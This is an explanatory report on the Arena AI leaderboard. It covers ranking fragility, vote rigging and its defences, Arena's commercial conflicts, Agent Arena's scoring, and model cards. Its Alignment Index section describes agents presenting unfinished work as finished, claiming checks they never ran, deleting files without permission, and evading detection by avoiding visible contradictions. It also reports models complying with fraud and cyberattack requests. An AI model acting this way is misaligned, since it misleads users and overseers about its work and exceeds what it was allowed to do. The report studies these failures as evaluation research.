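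Arena has become less specific about how much data it shares with developers of unreleased models. In 2025 LMArena offered them samples of up to 20% of the votes. According to its 2026 policy, Arena shares conversations with them to help them improve their models, but the policy doesn't specify a limit. Developers who test more variants can still expect to learn more about Arena's users.

LMArena had also promised that from 1 July 2025 it would release all the votes behind the public ranking, with model names but not necessarily the prompts. Outsiders could have used this data to check how often each public model appeared and when it stopped appearing. The 2026 policy no longer includes that promise.

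## How few votes or entries can change Arena's ranking

A ranking can be fragile even when Arena and the companies follow the rules, because the order of two closely matched models may depend on a few votes or on which other models are on the list.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, searched for small sets of votes whose removal would change the top model. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models. They then removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores.

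In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) was enough to move the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo into first place, ahead of the January 2024 version. In the two removed votes, the November version had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

Upsets like these affect a score most. The Bradley–Terry method chooses the scores so that each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A loss puts a model 0.5 wins below expectation if the match was even, and 0.95 wins below if the model had a 95% chance of winning. But for a model with 4,000 votes, mostly against opponents of similar strength, removing two such upsets would add only about a third of a point. Two votes can therefore change the leader only if the top two models are practically tied.

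The researchers ran the same check on other datasets. The last column uses Arena's older ranking method, in which models with overlapping margins of error could share first place.

| Dataset | Votes | Removed to change the top model | Removed to change who shares first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Vision Arena (images) | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
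| WebDev Arena (websites) | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.52%) |
| Search Arena (web search) | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 92 (2.74%) |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking is harder to change than Arena's because MT-bench uses 80 prepared questions and expert judges. MT-bench also covers only six models, and a shorter list has fewer near-ties. The problem also occurs outside AI. Removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team in a similar ranking of the NBA.

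These figures describe the worst case. When the researchers removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, the leader stayed the same in all 100 trials.

The percentages also make the result sound stranger than it is, because most votes don't involve either of the top two models. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by four points. By the same rough arithmetic, removing about 50 of Carbon's wins would have erased that lead, even though Arena had 9.2 million votes by then. Arena's published range of possible ranks was 1 to 3 for both models, so readers who checked it could see that their order was uncertain.

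### Reversed votes and missing models

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, compared several kinds of change on the same Chatbot Arena data. Their method changed which model ranked first by removing five votes, reversing three or adding nine. Neither team's method guarantees the smallest possible number, which may be why this one needed five removals and the other team's needed two.

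It takes many more changes to give the model that moves up a clear lead than to swap the two models. Removing two votes swapped the models in 22nd and 23rd place, but separating their margins of error in the new order took removing 19 votes. Across the datasets, a clear lead took about 13 times as many changes as a swap, on average.

Removing a whole model had a much broader effect. When the researchers deleted every battle involving the most influential model, 6.2% of all battles, 28 other models changed rank, some by up to ten places. They present this as a risk when leaderboards retire models. Arena's usual practice is milder. It gives a retired model no new battles but still counts its old votes.

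### Do other models affect the odds?

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the odds between two language models don't depend on which other models are on the list. If A is twice as likely as B to win when the two are compared, that should hold whether the list has three models or 300.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed this as a general principle of choice in 1959, and the economist Gérard Debreu published a counterexample a year later. In the best-known version, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. A blue bus then starts running on the same route. If the odds between the car and the red bus stay even, and the two buses are equally attractive, each option gets a third of the commuters, so the share who drive falls from a half to a third. In practice, the blue bus would take most of its passengers from the red one.

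Arena users see only two answers at a time, so their votes can't test this directly. But the assumption also implies that the odds between two models should match those predicted from their results against other models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024 and found that it fails for related models.

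For example, Llama 3 70B should have beaten the smaller Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of their battles, judging by their results against the same opponents. It actually won 64.7% of 7,797 battles, not counting ties. Bakshi and colleagues express such differences as a multiplier on the gap between two models' scores:

ln(chance A wins/chance B wins) = k × (strength of A − strength of B)

For unrelated models, k is 1. It was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes of the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. With a k of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%.

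One explanation is that people compare similar answers on the few details that differ, so the better answer wins more consistently. Personal taste matters more when the two answers are very different. The votes fit this explanation but don't prove it, because users may also disagree about features that related models share.

The size of the effect depends partly on how the calculation treats ties, which are more common between related models. If each tie counts as half a win, as on Arena, the three multipliers fall to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A newer set of 135,634 votes showed an effect in the same direction, but was too small to establish the effect's size.

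Correcting for related models barely changed the ranking. No model moved more than 8 points or three places, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The error matters more to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. That company would do better to compare the two directly. The researchers estimate that about 260 votes would measure the win rate to within about 3 percentage points.

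Bakshi and colleagues also had four language models choose among three answers. When the set included a near-copy of one answer instead of an unrelated answer, the odds that the models chose the third answer over the original rose by about 10%. This is the bus problem, since the copy took votes mostly from the original. But the effect was much weaker, and could have been zero, when the researchers compared choices within the same prompt. Some of the 10% increase may arise because related models do well on the same prompts.

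### The link to the Borda count

In an election under the Borda count, named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, each voter ranks all the candidates. A candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Dividing a candidate's total by the number of voters and rivals gives the chance that a random voter prefers it to a random rival. (HELM's mean win rate is the same idea, with scenarios in place of voters.)

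If every pair of models has equal weight, the Bradley–Terry method ranks models by average win rate, as a Borda count does. The method sets scores so that each model's expected wins equal its actual wins, and a higher score means more expected wins, so the model with the best average win rate gets the highest score. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo found this identity before Bradley and Terry. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves a version for people with different preferences. Arena weights its battles to even out the pairs, so its ranking should behave much like a Borda count, apart from pairs that have never met and adjustments such as style control.

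A well-known weakness of the Borda count is that adding a candidate can reverse the order of two others. Suppose 55 of 100 users prefer model B to model A, and 45 prefer A. With only these two models, B leads by 35 Arena points. Then someone adds C, a slightly worse copy of A. The 55 users who prefer B rank the models B, A, C, and the other 45 rank them A, C, B. The table shows how often each model wins.

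| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 45% | 100% | 72.5% |
| B | 55% | – | 55% | 55% |
| C | 0% | 45% | – | 22.5% |

A now has the best average, and the Bradley–Terry method puts it 92 points ahead of B. That lead implies A should beat B 63% of the time, although A still wins only 45% of their battles and voters' preferences have not changed.

This can happen only because the independence assumption is false here. B beats A more often than it loses to A, but C always loses to A and often beats B, so no single score for C can fit both of C's results. If the Bradley–Terry formula were exactly right and there were unlimited votes, adding C would not change the order of A and B.

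Real effects are smaller. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models, leaving out one family of models at a time. Removing a family could move another model up or down by as many as four places. Part of this was noise, because removing the same number of battles at random also changed some ranks.

### Extra copies and luck

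Extra entries can help a company even if the Bradley–Terry formula is exactly right, because each copy gets its own random set of votes. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated this by treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. They generated new votes, added up to five copies of each model and recorded the rank of the best copy. Some models gained seven or more places from one added copy.

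Entering copies of a model differs from testing private variants because every copy stays on the public list, so the company can't hide the ones that score low by chance. The company still benefits if buyers and journalists notice only its best result. The gains were larger on leaderboards with few votes per pair of models, such as coding, and for models whose scores were close to several others.

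### Moving one model on purpose

Fleisig and colleagues also measured how far someone could raise a chosen model in their 100,000-vote dataset. They tried three approaches separately:

- Dishonest votes raised models by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose more than ten. Votes in battles between two other models also helped, because they changed the scores of the chosen model's competitors.
- Chosen prompts raised models by up to 15 places, using votes that matched real users' preferences. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th after the researchers added more battles in Hungarian, a language in which it did relatively well.
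- Added entries also raised models by up to 15 places, but the average was less than three. These entries were copies of whichever existing model helped the chosen one most.

Adding entries and then choosing prompts raised one model by 45 places. This is the "combined" result in the paper's abstract, and it doesn't include dishonest votes. A rise this large was unusual, since only nine models rose more than ten places.

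The largest effects required a lot of interference. The researchers allowed up to 10,000 extra votes or prompts, about 10% of the dataset, and up to ten copies of a model. They assumed that each copy would perform exactly like the original and that dishonest voters could identify the models. The data came from the summer of 2024, and the researchers didn't try to change the rankings on the live site.

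They found that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Ten percent of the votes in Arena's text ranking would now be about 920,000. Some of Arena's specialised rankings are much smaller, with about as many votes as the test dataset, so the results apply more directly to those.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study carried out with Arena's developers, simulated dishonest voting using records of 1.7 million votes. In the simulation, 3,127 dishonest votes, or about 0.2% of the total, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first. Lower-ranked models usually had fewer votes and were easier to move.

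But collecting those 3,127 votes took about 206,000 prompts, because the chosen model appeared in so few battles. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* estimates that any one model appears in about 1% of new battles. A site therefore has many chances to notice the rigging, even if few votes are cast.

### Defences

By January 2025, Arena had bot protection, limits on how fast people could use the site and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and a test to tell people from bots. Arena said at the time that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. It has since added its filter for odd voting patterns, though it still invites people in its FAQ to vote as often as they like.

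None of these measures can stop a determined group. According to the 2025 study, someone with enough money could hire many people to vote, and a dishonest voter who otherwise votes in line with the public ranking is hard to detect. Publishing slightly inaccurate scores would make such voters easier to catch but would also mislead everyone else. Requiring logins makes fake accounts more expensive, though it may change who votes and what they ask.

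A more realistic aim is to make manipulation cost more. The researchers estimated that it would cost about $440 on a site with no protection. If the site ignored repeated prompts, each new prompt would cost about $2.20 to prepare, so the 206,000 prompts in the Claude example would cost about $450,000. Arena's existing limit on common prompts is weaker than a rule that ignores all repeats.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* restricts the ranking to "first-party foundation models", so outsiders would find it hard to add entries. For example, someone who wants to help one company's model can't simply submit ten copies of another company's model. But Arena's April 2026 policy doesn't limit how many similar models a company can list under its own name.

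Hays and colleagues propose asking each company to rank its own models in advance. If a model scores higher than one its maker ranked above it, the site lowers its score to match. Suppose a company submits two copies of a model and ranks the first higher. If the first scores 1,500 and the second 1,512, both get 1,500. The company's best score is always that of the copy it ranked first, so a second copy gives it almost no advantage. A company might give a false order to protect a model it cares about more, or might not know which model is better. The researchers therefore suggest a version that applies the company's order only when the models' margins of error overlap.

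Fleisig and colleagues suggest changing the ranking formula to one based on a variant of the Borda count used in the Pacific island nation of Nauru. The variant gives a voter's first choice 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, so that low-ranked candidates matter less. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count for some elections. Politicians in both countries have used added candidates and tactical votes to influence results, apparently with much less success in Nauru. Adapted to Arena's votes, the method reduced the largest rise caused by added entries from 15 places to 8, but the average rise went up slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

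Manipulation through the choice of prompts is the hardest kind to prevent because the votes can be honest. Fleisig and colleagues know of no protection against it, and suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. That would stop large numbers of Hungarian prompts from changing the overall ranking. But it would give Hungarian as much influence as English, so a few votes in a rarely used language could affect the ranking more than they do now.

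## Arena as a company: agent rankings and paying customers

Arena has defences against outsiders who try to move a model up its ranking, but the company decides how the ranking works. Since September 2025 it has also sold evaluations to some of the companies whose models it ranks. In June 2026 it launched a second kind of ranking, for AI agents, which depends more on the company's judgement because Arena has to define what counts as good work.

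### From a Berkeley project to a $3.1 billion company

Chatbot Arena began as one of several projects of the LMSYS research group. In September 2024 the group moved it to its own website to give it more independence (LMSys, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The researchers announced in April 2025 that they were forming a company. McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* reports that its legal name was Arena Intelligence Inc. and that the site had about a million visitors a month.

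The company raised $100 million in May 2025, before it had a product to sell. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, three times its value seven months earlier, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), published by Cooley, the law firm that advised on the deal, names the lead investors as Felicis, a venture capital firm, and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's assets. LMArena changed its name to Arena later that month, explaining that the project had grown beyond comparing language models. On 8 October 2026 Arena announced a further $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

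Arena began selling its first commercial product, AI Evaluations, in September 2025. The product is for businesses, software developers and AI labs that want to know how models perform with real users. By June 2026 Arena's annualised revenue had reached $100 million. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so Arena was probably earning about $8 million a month. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that revenue had more than tripled since December, and that the chief executive acknowledged it was consumption-based rather than recurring. An unhappy customer can therefore spend less the next month without cancelling a subscription.

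### Ranking the companies that pay

Felicis' *Arena*, the investor's page about the company, names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the labs that rely on its evaluations. TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, a podcast interview with two of the founders, discusses whether accepting money from these three companies is a conflict of interest. The podcast's notes also call the ranked companies "backers", but none of the three appears in Cooley's list of investors. However, venture capital firms often own shares in several AI companies, so it would be useful to know which of Arena's investors also have a stake in a company it ranks.

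In its defence, Arena says it ranks public models free of charge and under the same rules, whether or not their makers are customers. It has published the code that turns votes into scores, and in April 2026 it released the full history of its leaderboards. It also has a commercial reason to be fair, since few people would pay for results from an evaluator known to favour its clients.

The rankings provide some evidence for this defence. Google and Anthropic made eight of the ten highest-scoring models in the November 2026 text ranking, but OpenAI made none, so paying Arena evidently doesn't guarantee a high place.

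The commercial argument is strongest where customers compete with one another. If Arena quietly helped Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have a motive to complain and the staff to investigate. The argument is weaker for developers who pay nothing, because no customer would lose if Arena treated all its large customers slightly better than universities and small labs. Singh and colleagues complained of that kind of imbalance in 2025, before Arena had a product to sell, so money can't have been the only cause. But revenue from the large labs gives Arena a new reason not to correct it.

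Arena could favour someone without altering any votes, because it decides which models get extra battles, when to retire a model and which specialised rankings to publish. Outsiders can't see these choices in the open code.

Customers can also buy a detailed report on what Arena's users disliked and fix those things before release. The votes they then win are honest, but a developer that can't afford the report has less chance of winning them. Arena's own research suggests that its data is valuable for winning votes. In October 2026 Arena reported training image models on 5 million of its votes, combined with rewards for meeting written criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's live text-to-image ranking. Unlike the gain in Singh and colleagues' training experiment, this one appeared on the live site. However, the written criteria probably contributed to it, and a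 result with images may not carry over to text.

A customer's power to pressure Arena depends on its share of the revenue. If ten labs supplied half of the $100 million in equal parts, each would pay Arena $5 million a year. If one lab supplied a third, losing it would seriously hurt Arena. Arena could ease this concern by publishing each large customer's share, as Epoch AI does for most of its grants.

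Arena also has its own product to promote, a router called Max, which sends each request to the model predicted to do best. Arena built the first version in February 2026 from its users' votes. In October it announced a version for agents, reporting that it matched the best models on Arena's own agent ranking at a 37% lower cost. Arena designed the product, the test and the rules, and published the result, so this is a company-reported score.

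The income lets Arena keep testing new models. HELM stopped adding results in 2026, and Yupp, a rival site that also collected users' preferences, closed in March of that year. Arena also gives academics grants for research into AI evaluation. This is a good use of the money, but some of the people best qualified to audit Arena may now depend on it for funding.

### How Agent Arena scores a model

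Paired votes work poorly for agents because a session can run to hundreds of turns, and few people would do the same job twice just to compare two models.

In Agent Arena, which opened on 4 June 2026, each user works with one model. Arena picks that model at random at the start of a session and doesn't reveal its name, even after the user has given feedback. The software records, for example, whether the user approved the result and whether the model's commands failed.

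Arena makes the comparison fair by assigning models at random, so each gets about the same mix of jobs and users. If users picked their own models, programmers might give the hardest jobs to the model they trusted most, and its success rate could fall below that of a weaker model with easier work.

Arena calls the method causal tracing. For each kind of outcome, a model's score is the average result in its own sessions minus the average result of a baseline. The baseline is typically a model drawn at random from the list, with every model equally likely. In that case

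τ_j = Ȳ_j − (1/M) × Σ Ȳ_m

where τ_j is the score of model j, Ȳ_j is the average outcome in its sessions, M is the number of models and the sum runs over all of them. An outcome might be 1 if the user approved the work and 0 if not. Arena gives recent sessions more weight in these averages, so that the ranking keeps up as users and tasks change.

In this invented example, models X, Y and Z are on the list first, and W joins later.

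| Model | Approved tasks | Approval rate | Score before W joins | Score after W joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 of 100 | 70% | +10 | +5 |
| Y | 60 of 100 | 60% | 0 | −5 |
| Z | 400 of 800 | 50% | −10 | −15 |
| W | 80 of 100 | 80% | – | +15 |

The first baseline is 60%, the plain average of the three rates. Z had most of the sessions, so pooling all 1,000 tasks would instead give 53% and make X seem 17 points above average. Counting each model equally keeps the baseline from depending on how often Arena chooses to use each one.

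When W joins, the baseline rises to 65% and the other three scores each fall by 5 points, though none of those models has got worse. Scores from different months are therefore not comparable. But adding W can't change the order of X, Y and Z, because the formula subtracts the same number from all of them. This is an advantage over paired votes, where adding a near-copy of one model can reverse the order of two others.

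Chance has little effect on a model's results once it has many sessions. On 13 August 2026, Arena (2026) listed 49 models and 1,793,983 sessions, an average of about 36,600 per model. If every session produced a clear success or failure, the 95% margin of error on a model's success rate would be about half a percentage point with that many sessions.

### What random assignment can't fix

Many sessions won't produce a clear result, because users don't have to click anything when they finish. Suppose two models each do 60 of 100 tasks well, and half of the satisfied users click to approve. Half of the 40 dissatisfied users click to disapprove of the first model, but only a quarter do so for the second, perhaps because it apologises more politely. The first model gets 30 approvals and 20 disapprovals, a rate of 60%, and the second gets 30 and 10, a rate of 75%. If tasks without a click don't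 count, the second model seems 15 percentage points better, even though both did equally well. Assigning the models at random can't prevent this, because the difference arises after the assignment.

Replacing a model during a session could cause a similar problem. According to Arena, the system may switch to another model if a response is likely to fail and leave the session unusable. This is sensible for the user, but if the ranking dropped such sessions or credited them to the replacement, some of an unreliable model's worst failures would not count against it.

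Users can also approve work that is wrong. Someone who asks an agent for a financial analysis may not check the sums, just as voters in a battle may miss a mistake that is stated confidently. Arena introduced an adjustment for factual accuracy to its text and search rankings in July 2026, but the main agent score has no equivalent.

Finally, the results apply to models in Arena's own harness. In September 2026 Arena reported tests of 21 combinations of a model and a coding harness, and found that the harness could change the cost a lot even when success rates were similar. Arena could use its formula to estimate the separate effects of tools, instructions and harness if it chose them at random, as well as the model. At launch it ranked only orchestrators, the main models that decide which tools to use.

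### Five signals become four

Arena calls each kind of outcome a signal. It works out a separate score for each signal and then averages them. The table shows the five signals at launch and what had become of them by 18 November 2026, when Arena updated its method and introduced the name Agent Arena Index. ("Bash" is a widely used command line.)

| Signal in June | What it measured | By 18 November |
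|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click to approve or disapprove a task | Renamed Task Completion |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether messages of praise outnumbered complaints during a task | Unchanged |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the model's fix after a correction | Counts every turn that Arena can judge |
| Bash recovery | How many commands it took to recover from an error | Counts failures per command, renamed Bash Reliability |
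| Tool hallucination | Whether the model called a tool that doesn't exist | Not in the index |

Arena redefined steerability on 30 September. The old version looked only at turns where a user had corrected the model, so a model got no credit for being right the first time. Suppose that, over 100 turns, one model makes 40 mistakes and fixes 30 of them when the user objects, while another makes 5 and fixes 3. The old signal gave the first model 75% and the second 60%. If a turn passes when the user has nothing to correct, the first model gets 60% and the second 95%. (Arena's actual formula also penalises repeated corrections more heavily than a single one.)

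The bash recovery signal had the same fault, and Arena changed it on 12 October. The old signal excluded sessions without errors. A model that made 20 errors in 100 commands and recovered from each at the next attempt scored higher than one that made 2 errors and took 4 attempts to recover. The new signal counts errors, so the second model scores higher.

The old rules for spotting errors were also poor. They could count a software test that was meant to report a failure, or a valid search that found nothing, as the model's mistake, and they missed other errors when one command passed its output to the next. A language model now labels each command with its purpose, whether it failed and, if so, whose fault that was.

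Both changes make the signals better measures of what a user would want, but the way Arena made them is more open to question. Arena explained that the newest frontier models needed fewer corrections and that the old score hadn't captured this advantage. It therefore knew which kind of model would benefit when it changed the rule, and some of the companies that make such models are its customers. An evaluator with no customers might well have made the same change. It would still be safer to announce a new definition before calculating the scores, then publish them next to the old ones.

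The size of the effect is hard to establish. Arena wrote in October that many models had shifted, and promised to release past scores recalculated under the new definitions, but gave no figures in the announcement. In its August list of good-value models, the highest score was 12.19%, for Claude Opus 5. In a list published after both changes, Arena gave 20.35% for Claude Opus 5.5. The two lists have no model in common, and the average model had changed too, so there is no way to tell how much of the rise came from the definitions.

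Removing tool hallucination also raised the weight of each remaining signal from 20% to 25%. This change could most help models that often invent tools. For example, a model that scores +8, +6, +4 and +2 on the remaining signals and −10 on tool hallucination would average +2 over five signals and +5 over four.

The index now depends more on users' reactions. At launch, three of the five signals came from what users clicked or wrote, and two were technical signals from the computer's side of the session. Now three of the four signals come from users, and they make up 75% of the score instead of 60%. The remaining technical signal covers a minority of the work. In one week around launch, 41.1% of 128,244 sessions used the command line, and the tasks included a lot of research, planning and document writing.

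Anyone checking the index also needs to know which definition of Bash Reliability Arena is using, because its help page, updated on 18 November, gives two. Near the top, the page describes the signal as whether the model caused a failure, but the questions and answers below still describe it as the number of retries after a failure.

### Price and performance

Agent Arena reports the cost per task beside the score. HELM's overall rankings and Arena's votes don't take cost into account. These are five of the models on the later list, with the median cost per task over the previous 14 days.

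| Model | Score against the average model | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | +20.35% | $6.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | +15.15% | $4.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | +13.72% | $0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) | +5.13% | $0.19 |
| GPT-6 Luna (low) | −4.80% | $0.01 |

GPT-6.1 Sol costs about an eighth as much as Opus 5.5, and its lead over the average model is about two-thirds as large. For many buyers, this comparison is more useful than knowing which model ranked first.

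These costs come from real sessions, which is better than multiplying a company's advertised price by a guess at how much text a task needs. Arena found that some models with low advertised prices were expensive in practice because they took more steps or users needed more turns to get what they wanted.

### The Alignment Index

In its first analysis of agent sessions, Arena noticed that models sometimes "bluffed", presenting unfinished work as finished when they could have pointed out what was missing. Users may click to approve the work if they believe the model, so bluffing can raise a model's score on the main index.

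The Alignment Index, which Arena announced on the same day as its $200 million investment, tries to count such failures directly. It covers 27 models and about 90,000 sessions from real users, and Arena defines three kinds of failure:

- An unauthorised action goes beyond what the user asked for or permitted. Deleting files without permission is Arena's example.
- A false attribution credits the user with something that the evidence contradicts. A model might write, for instance, that the user had chosen a paid service when the user had never mentioned one.
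- A deceptive completion is a claim that a task is complete when it isn't. Claiming to have run checks that never took place would probably count.

None of these failures requires proof that the model meant to deceive anyone. The index counts a false claim to have run the tests whether the model lied or lost track of a long session, because the user is equally misled in both cases. This makes failures easier to count, but the index can't distinguish carelessness from deliberate deception.

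Arena named OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models. It found that newer generations did better than older ones, but that even the best models failed in ways that mattered to users.

The number of sessions limits how much the index can show about any one model. If the 90,000 sessions were spread evenly, each model had about 3,300. A failure that happens in 1% of sessions would turn up about 33 times, with a 95% margin of error of about a third of a percentage point. That is enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from 2%, but barely enough to distinguish it from 1.5%. A severe failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions would most likely not turn up at all.

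Judging errors matter even more when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails in 1% of its sessions, and the judge catches all of those failures but also wrongly flags 1% of the good sessions. About half of the flags would then be false. If the judge were stricter with one model's writing style than another's, the index would rank the models partly by style.

People could hardly read all 90,000 sessions carefully, since that would take 15,000 hours at ten minutes each. Arena already uses a language model to judge failed commands, but using one to review the sessions risks favouritism. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. The bias may be smaller when the judge answers a factual question, such as whether a file was deleted, than when it picks the better of two essays. Using several judges from different companies, and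 having people recheck a random sample, would show how large the bias is.

No judge can catch a false claim of success unless something in the session contradicts it. If a model says that it read a report carefully and the session shows only that it opened the file, nobody can tell whether the claim is true. A model that became better at avoiding visible contradictions would therefore score higher without becoming more honest.

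An unauthorised action can do more harm now than when Arena collected these sessions. On 27 October 2026, Arena began letting users connect Agent Mode to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. An agent that exceeds its instructions there could email a stranger, whereas in an isolated workspace it can usually damage only the files in it.

### Dangerous requests

The Alignment Index concerns models that do things their users didn't want. On 3 December 2026, Arena published a ranking of 15 open-weight models for the opposite problem, in which a model helps a user who wants something harmful.

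According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the ranking, Arena searched 180,000 real conversations for requests that a model should refuse and chose 735, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Each model tried each request five times in a workspace with no internet connection. Other AI models judged whether the model had actually helped in each of the roughly 55,000 attempts.

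The models complied in about 15% of attempts on average. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied least often (3.6%), followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (8.4%). MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied most often (44.2%).

If a request counts when any of the five attempts succeeds, the average share rises to 28.8%, and the share for MiniMax M3.1 Flash rises to 68.3%. Five independent attempts give a model more chances to comply, so the shares would rise even if the models' defences never weakened. 凤凰网 describes the rise as defences loosening when someone keeps asking, but no user was arguing with the models. If MiniMax M3.1 Flash had a 44.2% chance of complying on every attempt at every request, it would have complied at least once with about 95% of requests. The real figure is much lower, so the model must refuse some requests consistently and accept others nearly every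 time.

Models complied 26.9% of the time when they began by using a tool, compared with 2.1% when they began by writing a reply. Making models write first wouldn't necessarily make them safer, because a model that has already recognised a dangerous request is more likely to start with a refusal. In 29.5% of cases, models used a tool before eventually refusing, which a test based only on the final reply would have missed.

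Models complied with requests involving fraud more often (18.9%) than with those involving cyberattacks (11.6%). Arena describes the ranking as a preview and plans to test closed models by the same method, which will mean publishing failure rates for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

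## Model cards and system cards: what makers document about their own models

Arena's December ranking on dangerous requests covered only open-weight models. For closed models such as Claude and GPT-6, most public information about how they handle such requests comes from their makers' system cards. These are often hundreds of pages long, but they grew out of a proposal for a one- or two-page document.

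### The 2019 proposal

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), presented at a conference in January 2019. They were responding to faults discovered only after companies had put models into use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Her later research with others showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, and the documents supplied with them did not warn buyers of this.

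A model card has nine parts. One of the paper's two examples is a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

| Part | What the smile detector's card contains |
|---|---|
| Model details | A neural network developed by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
| Intended use | Finding smiling photos, adding cartoon smiles, describing pictures to blind people; unsuitable for judging emotions |
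| Factors | Gender and age group, as annotators judged them from appearance |
| Metrics | Four error rates, with 95% intervals |
| Evaluation data | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Error rates by gender, by age and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | The faces belong to public figures, and the researchers inferred nothing new about them |
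| Caveats and recommendations | No results by race or skin type, and only two gender categories |

Above all, Mitchell and colleagues want makers to report results separately for each relevant group of people, for combinations of groups, and for conditions such as lighting or camera type. To show why combinations matter, they describe a failed lawsuit from 1976 in which a Black woman accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women in hiring. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so neither fact showed how the company treated Black women.

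### What an average hides

The smile detector has a similar problem. Its false discovery rate, the share of photos labelled "smiling" in which the person isn't smiling, is much higher for older men than for any other group. These invented figures show how an overall average could hide that difference.

| Group | Photos labelled "smiling" | Wrong labels | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 5,000 | 200 | 4% |
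| Older women | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Younger men | 3,000 | 180 | 6% |
| Older men | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 570 | 5.7% |

A maker who published only the 5.7% would be telling the truth, but readers would not see the differences between groups. Splitting the results by gender alone gives 4.2% for women and 8% for men, and splitting them by age alone gives 4.8% for younger people and 9.5% for older ones. The 14% appears only when the results are split by both at once.

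The card reports four error rates because a single one can mislead. Suppose the detector recognises 90% of smiles and wrongly labels 5% of unsmiling faces, whatever the group. If half of the people in a group are smiling, about 5% of its "smiling" labels will be wrong. If only a fifth are smiling, about 18% will be. A high false discovery rate for older men could therefore mean that the detector reads their faces badly, or just that they smile less often in photographs. The other error rates help to tell these apart. (On the real card, men as a whole also had a higher false negative rate, so the detector missed more of their smiles.)

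Breaking results down by group also makes them noisier, because each group has fewer examples. For a rate of 14%, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points with 1,000 labelled photos of older men and about 7 with 100. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask for confidence intervals as well as rates.

The other example in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is the Perspective API, the toxicity detector that HELM later used to score language models. The first version did poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth treated different groups much more evenly. Results by group were especially useful because other people's evaluations later relied on the detector.

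Mitchell and colleagues didn't expect model cards to be enough on their own, so they also recommended outside audits. They wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who create it, and that a standard format was unlikely to prevent misleading cards.

### Cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face made model cards the standard way to describe a model on its site. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 models there in October 2022 and found that 32,111 of them (43%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used software to search each card for the expected sections.

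| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models with cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

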